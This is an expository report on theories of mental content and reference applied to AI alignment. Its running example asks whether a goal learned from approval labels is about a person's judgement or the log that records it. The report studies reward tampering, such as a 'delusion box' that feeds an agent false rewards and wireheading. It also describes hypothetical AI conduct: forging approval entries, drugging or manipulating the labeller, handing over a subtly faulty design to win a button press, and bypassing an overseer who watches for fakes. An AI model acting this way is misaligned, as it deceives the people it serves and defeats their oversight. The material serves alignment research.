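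### Constancy

Schulte proposed that constancy mechanisms determine how far along the causal chain content reaches. Such a mechanism keeps a response tied to one distal feature while the proximal stimulation varies. White paper looks white outdoors and in a dim room, although it sends far less light to the eye in the room. In the toad, an object one centimetre high can produce the same activity in T5(2) cells when its image takes up 2 degrees of the visual field and when it takes up 32. By geometry, the object is about 29 centimetres away in the first case and less than 2 centimetres away in the second. An object of that size is present every time the cells respond normally, whereas no single type of retinal image is present every time.

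Constancy alone does not exclude a long disjunction of retinal images, or the potassium. Schulte therefore added that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive, and if several are equally natural, the most immediate. A red speck and a potassium-rich insect are equally natural on this view, but the red speck is more immediate, so the toad represents the red speck.

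There is one log and one format for entries, so a constancy mechanism has no variation to overcome. An entry is present whenever R responds normally, and R has no determinate distal content. Suppose instead that a camera films Lund, and the system recognises her finger pressing the key from any angle and in any light. Content then reaches the finger movement, which stays constant while the images vary. It does not reach her judgement, because the movement is a perfectly natural cause and a more immediate one. An accidental press would therefore count as a correct detection. To reach the judgement, the system would have to cope with variation in how Lund shows approval, such as a press one day and a nod or a written comment the next. Under the rule about immediacy, content would then stop at her judgement and not extend to the drug or the employer's policy.

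The system must also have coped with this variation in the past. Balthazar imagines a species that has a constancy mechanism but lives for generations under uniform lighting. Each coloured surface then produces only one kind of light at the eye, so that light is present in every normal case, just as the colour is. The animals could cope with a change in lighting, but selection did not favour them for this ability because their ancestors never needed it. Similarly, a camera and a microphone would not help a system much if Lund had only pressed the key during training.

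Garson made three objections to Schulte's proposal. He argued that constancy mechanisms are only one way of getting from many stimuli to a single state, and that Dretske had already proposed the general idea. As Garson understands constancy mechanisms, they work within one sense, while Dretske allowed for several, and Schulte's argument for constancy supports Dretske's broader version equally well. Schulte could answer that he set out to explain only perception, but Garson replied that a more general theory is better if it explains the same things, because it shows what different cases have in common. The difference matters for a system that combines a log, a camera and a microphone, since Dretske's version already covers it.

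Garson also considers the naturalness condition ad hoc. It gives the right result, but Schulte adds it to the theory for that purpose, while Dretske only points out that some animals can learn new signs. Garson also denies that the potassium case is about distance. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and the dispute is over which property of the insect it represents. That description fits the insect case but not Lund's. Her judgement, the drug that influenced it and the policy behind it are separate events and things, and a theory has to choose between them just as it chooses between a worm and a retinal image.

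In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that Garson's criticisms miss their target and that the alternative based on Dretske is not viable, because it faces an empirical problem and a problem about changing response functions. A theory that depends on learning does raise both kinds of question. Biologists would have to find out whether toads can learn new signs of worms, and if they can't, the theory gives their states no determinate distal content. Learning may also change what a mechanism is for. Suppose developers add a second log to a system and train it again. If this gives R the new function of responding to either log, then R has a fixed list of stimuli at every stage, and Dretske's argument against lists no longer applies.

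Balthazar's main objection is to constancy itself. Visual systems can only achieve constancy by using something in the light that reaches them, and whatever they use is proximal. He illustrates this with a simple mechanism that treats the brightest region in view as white. If a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey one reflects half, they send 6 and 3 to the eye in light of intensity 6, and 3 and 1.5 in light of intensity 3. The amounts change, but the white surface is still the brightest region, so it still looks white. But if shadows leave the white surface in light of intensity 3 and the grey one in light of intensity 9, they send 3 and 4.5, and the grey surface looks white.

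The experience of white therefore follows "brightest region" at least as closely as it follows white surfaces. Schulte could say that a surface colour is more natural than a relation between regions of light. Balthazar replies that surface colours depend on relations too, since an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's current energy level and a free one. Real visual systems use much more complicated cues than brightness, but Balthazar expects the same argument to apply to them.

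### Four noisy links

Several of the theories above involve how reliably one thing indicates another. Suppose that reliability alone determined what R is about, so that R was about whatever it agreed with most often.

Let each variable in J → F → K → L → R be 1 or 0. Suppose J is 1 half the time, and each link copies the previous value correctly with probability 0.99 and reverses it otherwise. Let a(n) be the probability that two variables n links apart have the same value. They agree after one more link if they already agreed and the link copies correctly, or if they disagreed and the link makes an error:

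a(n + 1) = 0.99 a(n) + 0.01 (1 − a(n)) = 0.01 + 0.98 a(n)

Since a(0) = 1, this gives

a(n) = (1 + 0.98ⁿ) / 2

The table also shows mutual information, which is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. For two variables like these, it is 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

| Variable | Links from R | Agreement with R | Mutual information with R |
|---|---|---|---|
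| L, the log | 1 | 99.0% | 0.92 bits |
| K, the key | 2 | 98.0% | 0.86 bits |
| F, the finger | 3 | 97.1% | 0.81 bits |
| J, the judgement | 4 | 96.1% | 0.76 bits |

R agrees best with the log. The order does not depend on the particular numbers, because a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies to any chain in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its neighbour:

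I(J; R) ≤ I(F; R) ≤ I(K; R) ≤ I(L; R)

Here I(X; R) is the mutual information between X and R. If every link is perfect, all four quantities are equal and this measure doesn't distinguish the log from the judgement. With any ordinary noise, I(X; R) is highest for the log. The same theorem implies that R can't carry more information about the judgement than the log does, however the system processes the log.

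### Three logs

Adding independent routes changes the result. Suppose Lund's judgement reaches three logs, each of which matches it in 97 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent. R is 1 if at least two of the logs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

R agrees with the judgement if all three logs are right or exactly two are:

0.97³ + 3 × 0.97² × 0.03 = 0.9974

R disagrees with a particular log only if the other two logs both differ from it. Either that log is wrong and the others are right, or it is right and both of the others are wrong:

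0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291

So R agrees with the judgement in 99.7 per cent of cases and with any one log in 97.1 per cent, even though the judgement is further away along the causal chain. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which here applies to the three logs together.

However, "at least two logs read 1" agrees with R in every case, because that is how the system calculates R. This condition is a disjunction: logs 1 and 2 read 1, or logs 1 and 3 do, or logs 2 and 3 do. The judgement can agree with R more often than each log does only if there are several partly independent routes to R. But then some combination of the routes' states is enough to produce R, and R follows that combination without error. A solution to the distality problem can therefore bring back the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober made a similar reply to a referee who suggested that an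 object might be more probable, given a belief state, than any one retinal state. They said the object might still be less probable than the disjunction of all those retinal states.

Schulte's preference for less disjunctive contents would exclude the list of pairs. It might not exclude "most of the logs read 1", which describes the same condition without an "or" and resembles Balthazar's "brightest region". With 101 logs, a list of the smallest sufficient combinations would have about 2 × 10²⁹ entries, while the short description would stay the same length. Artiga's rule might favour the judgement, because the judgement explains why the logs usually agree, but that reason is not available in a theory based only on probabilities.

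The advantage over a single log also depends on the errors being independent. If someone sets all three logs to the opposite of Lund's judgement in more than about 2.6 per cent of cases, R matches each log more often than it matches her judgement.

### Theories that use only probabilities

Roche and Sober found that none of their eight basic theories or 240 combinations could solve both problems. Two of the eight are equivalent, which leaves seven distinct theories. Joining two or more of these gives 120 combinations with "and" and 120 with "or".

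Their tests were deliberately easy. A theory passes if it gives the right content under at least one possible assignment of probabilities, even if nothing in the world has those probabilities. In the table, B means that the belief state occurs, and X is a candidate for its content.

| The state is about X if and only if | Can it choose "dog" over "dog or fox"? | Can it choose the dog over the retinal image? |
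|---|---|---|
| P(X given B) = 1 | no | no |
| P(B given X) = 1 | yes | no |
| B makes X more probable | yes | no |
| X is the most probable candidate given B | no | yes |
| B is more probable given X than given any other candidate | yes | no |
| B raises the probability of X by the largest amount | yes | no |
| X raises the probability of B by the largest amount | yes | no |

A calculation from their proof shows why distance is such an obstacle. Suppose X affects B only through a more proximal cause C. Then

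P(B given X) − P(B) = [(P(C given X) − P(C)) / (1 − P(C))] × [P(B given C) − P(B)]

Unless X guarantees C, the first bracket is less than 1, so X raises the probability of B by less than C does. In the chain of noisy links, let B be R = 1, C be L = 1 and X be K = 1. The first bracket is then (0.99 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.98, the same factor by which each extra link weakened the connection.

Only one of the theories can make a state about the dog rather than the retinal image. It assigns the state whichever candidate is most probable given that state, which can produce the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose Lund approves of 90 pieces of work out of 100, but a faulty key loses half of her approvals, so the log shows 45 entries. R is active for all 45. It is also active by mistake for a fifth of the other 55, whether or not she approved of them. That adds 11 cases, nine of which she approved of.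 Of the 56 pieces of work for which R is active, 45 (80 per cent) have an entry and 54 (96 per cent) have her approval. On this theory, R is therefore about approval, but mainly because Lund approves of nearly everything. The theory also cannot rule out that R is about "approval or forgery".

Roche and Sober tried replacing these measures with the standard correlation coefficient and with mutual information. Each solved the disjunction problem but not the distality problem. One unusual measure, which chooses the candidate X with the largest difference between P(X given B)² and P(X)², solved both. They did not recommend it, because there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities and because it fails a harder version of the disjunction problem, in which dogs and foxes both make the state more likely. They concluded that the failures so far are no reason to abandon the approach.

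Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, are more pessimistic. They discuss theories by Chris Eliasmith, Marius Usher and Robert Rupert that drop Dretske's demand for a probability of one. On these theories, roughly, a brain state represents whatever has the strongest statistical connection with it. Neuroscientists often work in a similar way when they look for the stimulus that makes a cell respond most.

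According to Artiga and Sebastián, the theories choose causes that are too close. The fusiform face area of the brain becomes active when people see faces, and scientists usually say that it represents faces. But faces affect it through earlier stages of visual processing, for example in the thalamus, and its activity should depend even more strongly on those stages. The theories then imply that it represents activity in another part of the brain. Eliasmith tried to avoid this by excluding anything connected to the state by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián object that some brain states do represent other brain states, and that the rule would not exclude light anyway. For R, the rule would exclude a log that the computer writes and reads, but the next candidate along the chain is the key, not Lund.

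Artiga and Sebastián also argue that the theories make content depend too much on how common things are. Harmless droneflies look like bees, and predators avoid both. Suppose a predator's brain state occurs in 60 per cent of its encounters with either insect, and droneflies make up 60 per cent of those encounters. Droneflies then cause most occurrences of the state. Artiga and Sebastián say the state still represents bees, because otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator passes up a harmless meal. Killing bees would make the state wrong more often without changing what it represents. By the same reasoning, if accidental key presses came to outnumber real approvals, R's content would not have to change from approvals to key presses.

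They suggest that theories of content should appeal to function, and they accept that statistical connections might then add little to the explanation. R can have the function of registering Lund's approval even though it matches the log more closely. Developers can measure how closely R follows the log and how closely it follows her, which helps predict what the system will do when the two differ. On this view, though, those measurements alone cannot show whether R is mistaken when it follows a forged entry.

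## Teaching a goal through labels and sensors, 2011–2020

While philosophers asked which link of a causal chain a state is about, AI researchers asked what an agent would do if it could interfere with the chain. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied idealised agents with access to a "delusion box", which can replace anything the agent observes before the agent observes it. The agent itself writes the box's program. An agent whose utility is an observed reward can make the box show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to there being such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

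P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent's average reward without the box is 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists to use it. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent whose goal depends only on its observations would use the box too. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use it constantly, because an agent learns nothing about its environment from observations it has programmed itself.

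Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the model. In his first example, the environment has three bits, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v, and scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also overwrite what it sees. Since r always takes the value s had one step earlier, an agent that watches s can work out r. An agent that overwrites its view has to predict the sequence instead, with a one per cent chance of error at each step. The agent does not overwrite its observations, because it would lose information it needs and gain nothing. Hibbard gave examples rather than a general proof, and he noted that in a perfectly predictable environment an agent with an accurate model would have no reason to keep observing.

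The designers still have to tell the agent which variable r is, and they cannot name it in the code because the model does not exist until the agent has learned it. Hibbard has them write a specification for the agent to match against its model. In the example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". For a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, it might include his name, address and photograph. The specification picks out its target the way the description theory says a name does, so one meant for Lund could come to fit Weber. It may also match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

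In a footnote, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes reward maximisers from systems whose utility function is about states of affairs, and assumes that advanced AI will be of the second kind. But developers of language models later trained them with rewards based on human labels. They hope this training will give the system a goal about approval, without their writing a specification of approval into it. The labels therefore have to take the place of Hibbard's specification.

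Soares (2015) writes in *The Value Learning Problem* that a system that learns from labelled examples must find "the referents of the labels in the training data" inside its own model. It must also find them again when the model changes. Suppose programmers want a system to make diamond, and label outcomes by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. The system later replaces its atomic physics with a model of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its goal identifies carbon by a feature of the old model, it will find no carbon, although the diamonds have not changed. On Putnam's account, people avoided this mistake with the word "water", and chemists could discover what water was without changing what the word referred to.

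### The strawberry and the webcam

In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a teacher showing an AI strawberries through a webcam. The AI receives only patterns of pixels, so it might learn the concept of a strawberry that causes such patterns, or only the concept of the patterns. In the second case, it could achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. Yudkowsky calls the strawberry a "proximal cause" of the pixels, though in this report's terms it is a distal cause.

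He suggested that a toy demonstration of a solution would need an algorithm that

1. has a causal model of its environment;
2. can learn concepts at any level of that model, including sense data;
3. can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
4. could deceive its own senses or make fake objects;
5. pursues only the goal about the cause, even when it could deceive itself.

The second and fourth conditions keep a system from passing just because it lacks an ability. A program that doesn't hold up a picture of a strawberry because it can't has not shown that it wants a real one. Hibbard's agent can overwrite its observations but doesn't. It still fails the third condition, because its designers gave it its goal in words.

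Yudkowsky's longer page about the strawberry, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, adds the labels. It divides the teacher's work between User1, who puts objects on the pedestal, and User2, who presses the button. The labels then come at the end of this sequence:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 takes it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

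The strawberry on the pedestal affects the AI by two routes, through the webcam and through User2. An AI could make no mistakes about the webcam, never confusing a strawberry with a picture of one, yet still take the label to mean that someone has pressed the button. It could also take the label to refer to a cause too far back, since "comes from a strawberry farm" may separate the examples as well as "is a strawberry" does.

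### Why labels favour the log

If the shape of a strawberry makes User2 press the button, the concept "whatever makes someone press the button" already accounts for the shape. A concept based on a later step in the causal sequence reflects everything that influenced that step, including accidents that a concept based on an earlier step would miss. Yudkowsky concludes that, for an AI that understands the whole sequence, the concept that best predicts the labels will always be whatever makes the button go down.

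In the approval example, if each link reverses one value in a hundred, as in the earlier chain, the log differs from the judgement in about 2.9 per cent of cases. These error rates are hypothetical, but the data-processing inequality implies that any ordinary noise gives the same ordering.

| Candidate meaning of the label | Labels that do not fit, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| The person judged the work good | about 290 |
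| Her finger moved | about 200 |
| The key closed | about 100 |
| The log shows approval | 0 |

A learner could keep the first candidate and treat the 290 cases as errors. Suppose it can find out afterwards what happened at each link. It gives a probability of 0.971 to a label that fits the judgement and 0.029 to one that doesn't. Compared with a candidate that fits perfectly, the judgement then loses, on average,

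−0.971 log₂ 0.971 − 0.029 log₂ 0.029 ≈ 0.19 bits per label.

That makes 19 bits for 100 labels and about 1,900 for 10,000. If the judgement is simpler than the log, a learner's preference for simpler concepts could outweigh 19 bits. But enough labels will outweigh any preference of fixed strength.

This argument assumes that the learner picks the concept that matches the labels most closely. It could instead treat the labels as evidence of something else, as the standard formula for reward models does when it allows for noise in people's preferences. The 290 cases count against the claim that the label is the judgement, but not against the claim that it is fallible evidence of the judgement. If the slips are random and leave no trace, both readings predict future labels equally well. If the slips have visible causes, such as a key that sticks in damp weather, the system needs to model the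 key to predict them, but its goal can still concern only the person. The argument therefore shows that accuracy on the labels gives no reason to prefer a goal about the person, and favours a goal about the log under the simplest rule for choosing a concept. It does not prove that a capable system must end up with a goal about the log.

Experiments do not help the AI find out whether the label means that Lund approved or that the log shows approval. If it forges an entry for work that she rejected and then checks the label, the label is positive. By the calculation above, this trial counts against the hypothesis that the label means Lund's judgement by log₂(1/0.029), or about 5 bits, as much as one accidental press during training. The AI can repeat the trial as often as it likes, but it learns only what makes the log show approval, which it already knew. Dretske's test with rust and air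 avoids this problem because the teacher knows which samples are water and can correct the child. A forged entry could teach the AI that the log is not the goal only if Lund's verdict on the forgery reached the AI by another route. Yudkowsky imagines a third person who watches for fakes and presses an override button, but the AI could model that person too, and then manipulate or bypass her.

The trouble may begin only after training has gone well for some time. An AI that knows about strawberries but not about people cannot learn a goal about User2's psychology. If it later comes to understand her while still revising its idea of the goal, the downstream concept starts to fit better. Its good behaviour early on would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

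### Yudkowsky's remedies

Yudkowsky discusses several ways to keep the AI's goal directed at the strawberry. One is conservatism, which means achieving the goal through events as similar as possible to those in the positive examples. If User1 always bought strawberries at a supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand from the same shop. He raises no objection to this approach there. It would handle some of the approval cases well. A conservative system would not drug Lund if nobody drugged her during training, and it would not forge entries if every training entry had followed a key press. However, every new piece of work differs somehow from the old ones, so developers who want useful work have to say which differences matter, and that depends on what the labels were about.

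Another remedy is for the AI to ask its teachers what they meant. It has to ask in words, or describe a hypothetical case in detail, because real experiments always favour the downstream concept. If it asks Lund whether a forged entry would count as approval, she can say no, even though the log would have recorded approval. Soares points out that choosing the questions is hard. A system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and only ask whether people need brains long after its programmers had lost interest. Lund's answer is also another signal from her, so the AI has to treat it as a statement about the goal and not as another event to bring about.

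The last remedy is to restrict the concept itself. Developers could require a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, and forbid any relation that passes through User2 or the button. Yudkowsky objects that the AI might still define "strawberry" by properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a model of what User2 would believe on seeing it. A plastic strawberry good enough to fool her would have those properties. He does not think the problem is hopeless. An algorithm might detect when a description of the fruit starts to include facts about User2, or collect all such facts in its model of her. Developers might also cap the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough. He suggests testing such ideas on a toy version of User2 who makes regular mistakes, with new ways to reach the button appearing only after training.

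These restrictions work better for a goal about strawberries than for one about approval. A strawberry is simpler than a person's opinion of it, so a limit on complexity keeps the goal away from User2. But a key closure is simpler than a judgement, so the same limit would push the goal away from Lund's judgement and towards her key. A rule against concepts that pass through the labeller would exclude her altogether and leave a goal about features of the work. Developers who want the goal to be about her judgement need a rule that allows concepts about what a person thinks but excludes concepts about her pressing the key.

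### Examples as a way of pointing

A parent who points at three dogs and says "dog" expects the child to work out what they have in common and to ignore the finger. Developers who teach human values by example similarly rely on the AI to work out what their examples refer to. In the simplest design, one part of the AI builds a model of the world from unlabelled observations, a second looks for what the labelled examples have in common, and a third plans how to bring about more of it.

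Examples usually have many things in common. An image classifier may recognise dogs by the texture of their fur without learning their outline, or treat the grass behind them as part of being a dog. Soares retells an old story about a program that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods. The pictures with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to measure brightness. More varied pictures would have exposed that mistake. But people choose the examples however varied they are, so "the sort of thing people choose as an example" fits every one. The design therefore works only as long as the AI fails to find the true explanation of its training data. A more capable AI might look for whatever people could be led to choose, such as a bad outcome with a persuasive advertisement.

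To avoid this, the AI would need a way to get from an act of pointing to the thing the person meant. Kripke's account of names explains what a name refers to, but not how a listener who hears an unfamiliar name can find that out. People usually do so by working out what the speaker was trying to convey. An AI could likewise treat User2 as someone with beliefs and purposes, and conclude that she pressed the button for the scarf by accident. This is Grice's account of meaning applied from the listener's side. Under this approach, Lund's 290 errors reflect her equipment and her attention, and are no longer evidence against the view that her judgement is the goal. The approach also requires the AI to represent her intentions correctly, so it presupposes a theory of content for those representations.

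### Variables in a person's own model

A person's intentions also have to be about something, and what they are about may not exist. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a person as an agent with a network of variables linked by cause and effect. Most of them are latent, which means that she infers them and never observes them directly. She sees light, but cares about trees, cars and other people. She acts so as to maximise

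E[u(X)],

the utility she expects from the variables X in her model. Yet she wants u(X) itself to be high, and not only her estimate of it. She may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although she will never find out. She can even value the happiness of people she never thinks about. If u is the sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, she can decide by comparing values of f(X₃) and ignore the rest.

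Wentworth describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she notices a picture of a mass grave, usually in a news report. The AI may then conclude that she wants mass killings kept out of the news, confusing the evidence she relies on with what she is estimating. If the AI instead asks her to rank descriptions of its possible actions, the result depends on how well she can foresee their effects, and someone from a premodern society could not say much about genetic engineering.

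Suppose, though, that she values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts her model of the world, it will make bad predictions. If it uses a better model without ghosts, her utility function loses an input. Wentworth's pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. He thinks some variables clearly do. Even an alien could recognise trees as a repeated pattern, because examining one tree yields information about others. Lewis might have said that trees are a fairly natural kind. A reviewer of Wentworth's post objects that people's models change as they learn, so a theory should also explain how their values apply to every model they might come to accept.

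This casts doubt on the first variable in the approval example. The chain treats J, the judgement, as a single event with a definite place and time, but "approval" is a concept from people's ordinary model of one another. If research on the brain found only a loose group of reactions, such as relief, interest and willingness to press a key, there might be no exact event that corresponds to J, though the key and the log would still exist.

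### The compressed pointer

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) discusses a similar case. People speak of depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might understand all the symptoms but have no single variable for depression, while people can only think of it as one thing. The AI should not aim to convince people that it has cured depression, nor should it go back to their cruder model. Demski proposes that people must be able to believe that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the true value rather than their own estimate. They could believe this while accepting that the AI knows more, just as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's diagnosis over her own.

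He lists this as one of several related problems. Another is the compressed pointer problem. Nobody can write out everything that people value, so developers need to give a system a small amount of information that points at human values, so that it will do its best to learn them. The system's utility function could be much simpler than a human's, just as a wish to help a stranger is simpler than everything the stranger wants. Causal descriptivism offers such a pointer. "The person who in fact caused the entries made before deployment" identifies Lund in a few words, and the AI can find out later what she approves of.

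A compressed pointer creates a new risk, because the AI may be able to change what the pointer leads to. Demski distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem is that an agent may seize its own reward button. Daniel Dewey's answer was to have the agent evaluate its plans with its present utility function, so that a plan to press the button scores badly unless the function already favours pressing it. The hard problem is that a system whose goal is to satisfy human values may alter those values to make them easier to satisfy. The drug case is an example of the hard problem, because the AI changes Lund's judgement while leaving the log alone and still pointing at that judgement.

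One solution is to define the goal by what Lund valued at a particular time, such as just before anyone switched the system on. The system cannot change those past values, but it may resist her when she changes her mind, and may even manipulate her later self on behalf of the earlier one. If the goal instead tracks what she values at each moment, it changes when her values do, and the system's plans may be inconsistent over time. Demski also discusses a proposal, which he thinks comes from Stuart Armstrong, to remove the system's influence over people from its model before it makes plans. In his example, Sally and Ben sit in the same room and are equally easy to influence. If the system must ignore its influence on Sally alone, it will expect the two to react differently to the same words, and its plans may make no sense.

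Demski responds to the problem of labels by treating no feedback as the final standard. Feedback on outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that has learned the intended concept from one that models the person giving the feedback, because both produce the outputs that person rewards. He suggests that people could also give feedback on how the system reasons, and tell it that one interpretation is better even though it predicts slightly less well. This would give the learner a reason to accept 290 misfits. The approach requires people to have some access to the system's reasoning, and the system to understand their comments as intended. Demski later looked to teleosemantics for an account of such understanding.

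### Understanding and pursuing

A natural objection is that capable systems will find all this easy. If someone asks a language model with a robot arm to pass the butter, the model can work out which nearby yellow object the person means. A system trained on enough human writing can presumably also say that a plastic strawberry is not a strawberry. On this view, an English phrase already picks out its object well enough, and developers can use it without a theory of reference.

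Soares gives the usual reply that working out what its designers intended does not give a system a motive to do it. People know that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. Or suppose an AI's goal is to get a person to press a button, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what she wants and still give her a design with faults she won't notice until after she has pressed the button.

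A defender of the objection can accept this and answer that it concerns motivation, not reference. An alien might discuss human happiness with us until we agree about every case, yet not care whether anyone is happy. Its word refers to happiness as ours does, so any remaining problem is how to make it care. The distinction is fair, but reference matters again when developers try to give the alien a motive. If it obeys commands, a precise sentence is enough. If it learns only from rewards, they have to reward it for human happiness and not for smiles, and the labels don't settle which of the two is being rewarded, as Yudkowsky described. If they can operate on its brain, they have to find the part that represents happiness.

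"Understands what I mean" can also mean two different things. An AI may use "approval" for the same things Lund does, or it may predict very accurately what she will say and do when anyone uses the word. Training on text directly rewards prediction. The two abilities would normally go together, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the AI uses the word for the same things, because a model of what people call approval is causally one step further from approval itself.

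The objection is right that a capable system in the approval example is likely to have a concept of what the person thinks of its work. It is also likely to have concepts of her finger, her key and the log, since it needs them to understand its own situation. Greater understanding therefore makes both the intended goal and its rivals available to training. If the goal state R is built out of one of these concepts, we can use a theory of reference for beliefs to work out what each concept is about, but not which one R uses. Asking the system what "approval" means will not reveal that either, because a system with a goal about the log could give the same correct answer.

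## Theories of reference proposed for alignment, 2019–2026

A capable AI has separate concepts of Lund's approval, her key and the log, and its training labels do not show which of them its goal is built from. Two writers on alignment have proposed general theories of content that could help settle this. In June Ku's theory, content depends on how a system reasons, and in Abram Demski's, it depends on what shaped the system.

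### From sense data to their causes

Ku's theory is part of a plan for giving an AI an ethical goal, which Ku released in 2019 as code with a commentary. The introductory post, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The AI uses this model, instead of learning from labels, to work out what people believe and value, and from that computes the quantity it should maximise. The theory therefore applies first to Lund's own desires, though we can also apply it to R.

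The AI begins by finding out which brain states work as beliefs, preferences and decisions, before asking what any of them is about. It looks for a decision algorithm, which is a formal description of an agent, that matches the brain. Let T be the rule that takes the brain from one state b to the next, and D the rule that does the same for the algorithm. In outline, there must be a translation f from brain states to states of the algorithm such that

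f(T(b)) = D(f(b)).

Running the brain and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. An algorithm with a single unchanging state would pass this test without explaining anything, so Ku adds further criteria. According to the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best algorithm compresses the brain's causal behaviour, has coherent probabilities, chooses sensible means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible.

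The AI then assigns content to the states it has found. The simplest states are sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, so each means roughly "this is happening". Ku builds all other content from these using logic and causal structure. She thinks the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A system refers to something outside itself when thoughts about "the cause of this and that sensory state" explain its workings and behaviour better than thoughts about the sensory state alone. Her example of the right kind of reasoning is reasoning that obeys the axioms of Judea Pearl's causal models.

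Pearl's models distinguish seeing that something is so from making it so. Take the chain in which Lund approves of half the work and each link makes one error in a hundred. Then

P(J = 1 | L = 1) = 0.971

P(J = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.5

The expression do(L = 1) means that someone sets the log by hand, which disconnects it from the key. A system that reasons this way treats an ordinary entry as good evidence of approval, but it does not expect a forged entry to change what Lund thinks.

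This case, which Ku does not discuss, illustrates the evidence her theory requires. Suppose a system ignores its own forgeries, discounts entries when the key is sticking, and accepts spoken praise when the key has failed. We could describe it as tracking log entries, but we would need a separate exception for each behavior. The hypothesis that it tracks the cause of the entries explains all three.

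Ku applies the same rule to desires. If a system knows that a forged entry would not impress Lund and forges it anyway, the better explanation is that it wants entries. If it passes up a safe chance to forge one, it becomes more plausible that it wants her approval. The theory can therefore distinguish between goals that fit the training labels equally well. But it does so by considering how the system would respond to every possible input, which nobody can check for a large network.

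"The cause of this entry" also has too many referents, since the key, the finger and the judgement are all causes of it. A system can't pick out the judgement by counting three steps back, because we could divide the chain more finely and count the nerve impulses between the judgement and the finger. Its model must give approval a role that nothing else in the chain has, such as being the common cause of a press, a smile and a compliment. A system with access only to the log may have no such role in its model. To refer to Lund herself, a system must also represent one person as the source of approvals on different days.

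Under Ku's plan, Lund's approval clearly would not count if a drug made her approve of bad work. The AI's goal is to maximise what a person would value if she made better decisions by her own higher-order standards, meaning her standards for what to value and how to decide. Ku excludes changes in value that come from anything else, such as noise or bias, and calls them distortions. The drug's effect would be a distortion. However, an AI with this goal would not be pursuing her approval as such. It might withhold work that she would approve of at first but reject on reflection.

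Ku's theory takes as given the division of the world into objects and variables, so it does not say how an AI would arrive at that division, which is a large part of the pointers problem. A reader of the code raised the related worry that people's models of the world are partly wrong, so whatever in the world most closely matches the structure of someone's model may not be what that person wants to refer to. Ku reported in 2019 that the only uncomputable step she knew of was measuring Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data), and that an approximation could replace it. She said the remaining steps were computable in principle but might take an astronomically long time.

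### A heater or a cooler

In 2021 Ku posted a talk about the project, and a reader objected that desires concern the world and not only the brain. The reader described a thermostat in which a metal spring bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. Nobody can say what the thermostat's goal is without knowing whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner. We would also need to look at the wiring to find out whether two such thermostats have conflicting goals.

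The reader thought people were similar. If a superintelligence first met a human who was stimulating the reward centres of his own brain, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. It might conclude instead that they value nutritious food or healthy babies if it first met them in the environment where they evolved. The brains are much the same in both cases but are connected to different things.

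Ku replied that a thermostat-like system refers only to its own sensory states, and that people can refer to more for some reason other than having different external causes. She took the reader to be defending a causal theory of reference and called her own approach neo-descriptivist. On her view, a term has an intension, which is roughly a function from possible worlds to what the term refers to in each. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals in our world, but their intensions differ because some possible animals have only one of these organs. An intension does not depend on the external world, so it can help explain what goes on inside a brain.

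If R's content is "the approval of whoever causes these entries by judging the work", its intension yields

Monday, when Lund has the key → Lund's approval

Tuesday, when Weber has the key → Weber's approval

a day when every entry is forged → nobody's approval

Two identical systems, one trained on Lund's judgements and the other on a stranger's, would have the same intension but refer to different people. Ku can therefore agree with Putnam that reference depends on history and still hold that the systems are psychologically alike. But under the intension above, the goal can move from Lund to Weber. To keep it on Lund, the description has to mention whoever *actually* caused the entries, as in causal descriptivism.

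The reader denied holding a causal theory and said the disagreement was about something else. A being with perfect knowledge of a brain's physics could predict which button its owner would press without attributing beliefs or desires to her. If external reference depends on which attribution explains better, the reader asked, "better explanation for whom?" The reader would want to tell such a being to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or desire.

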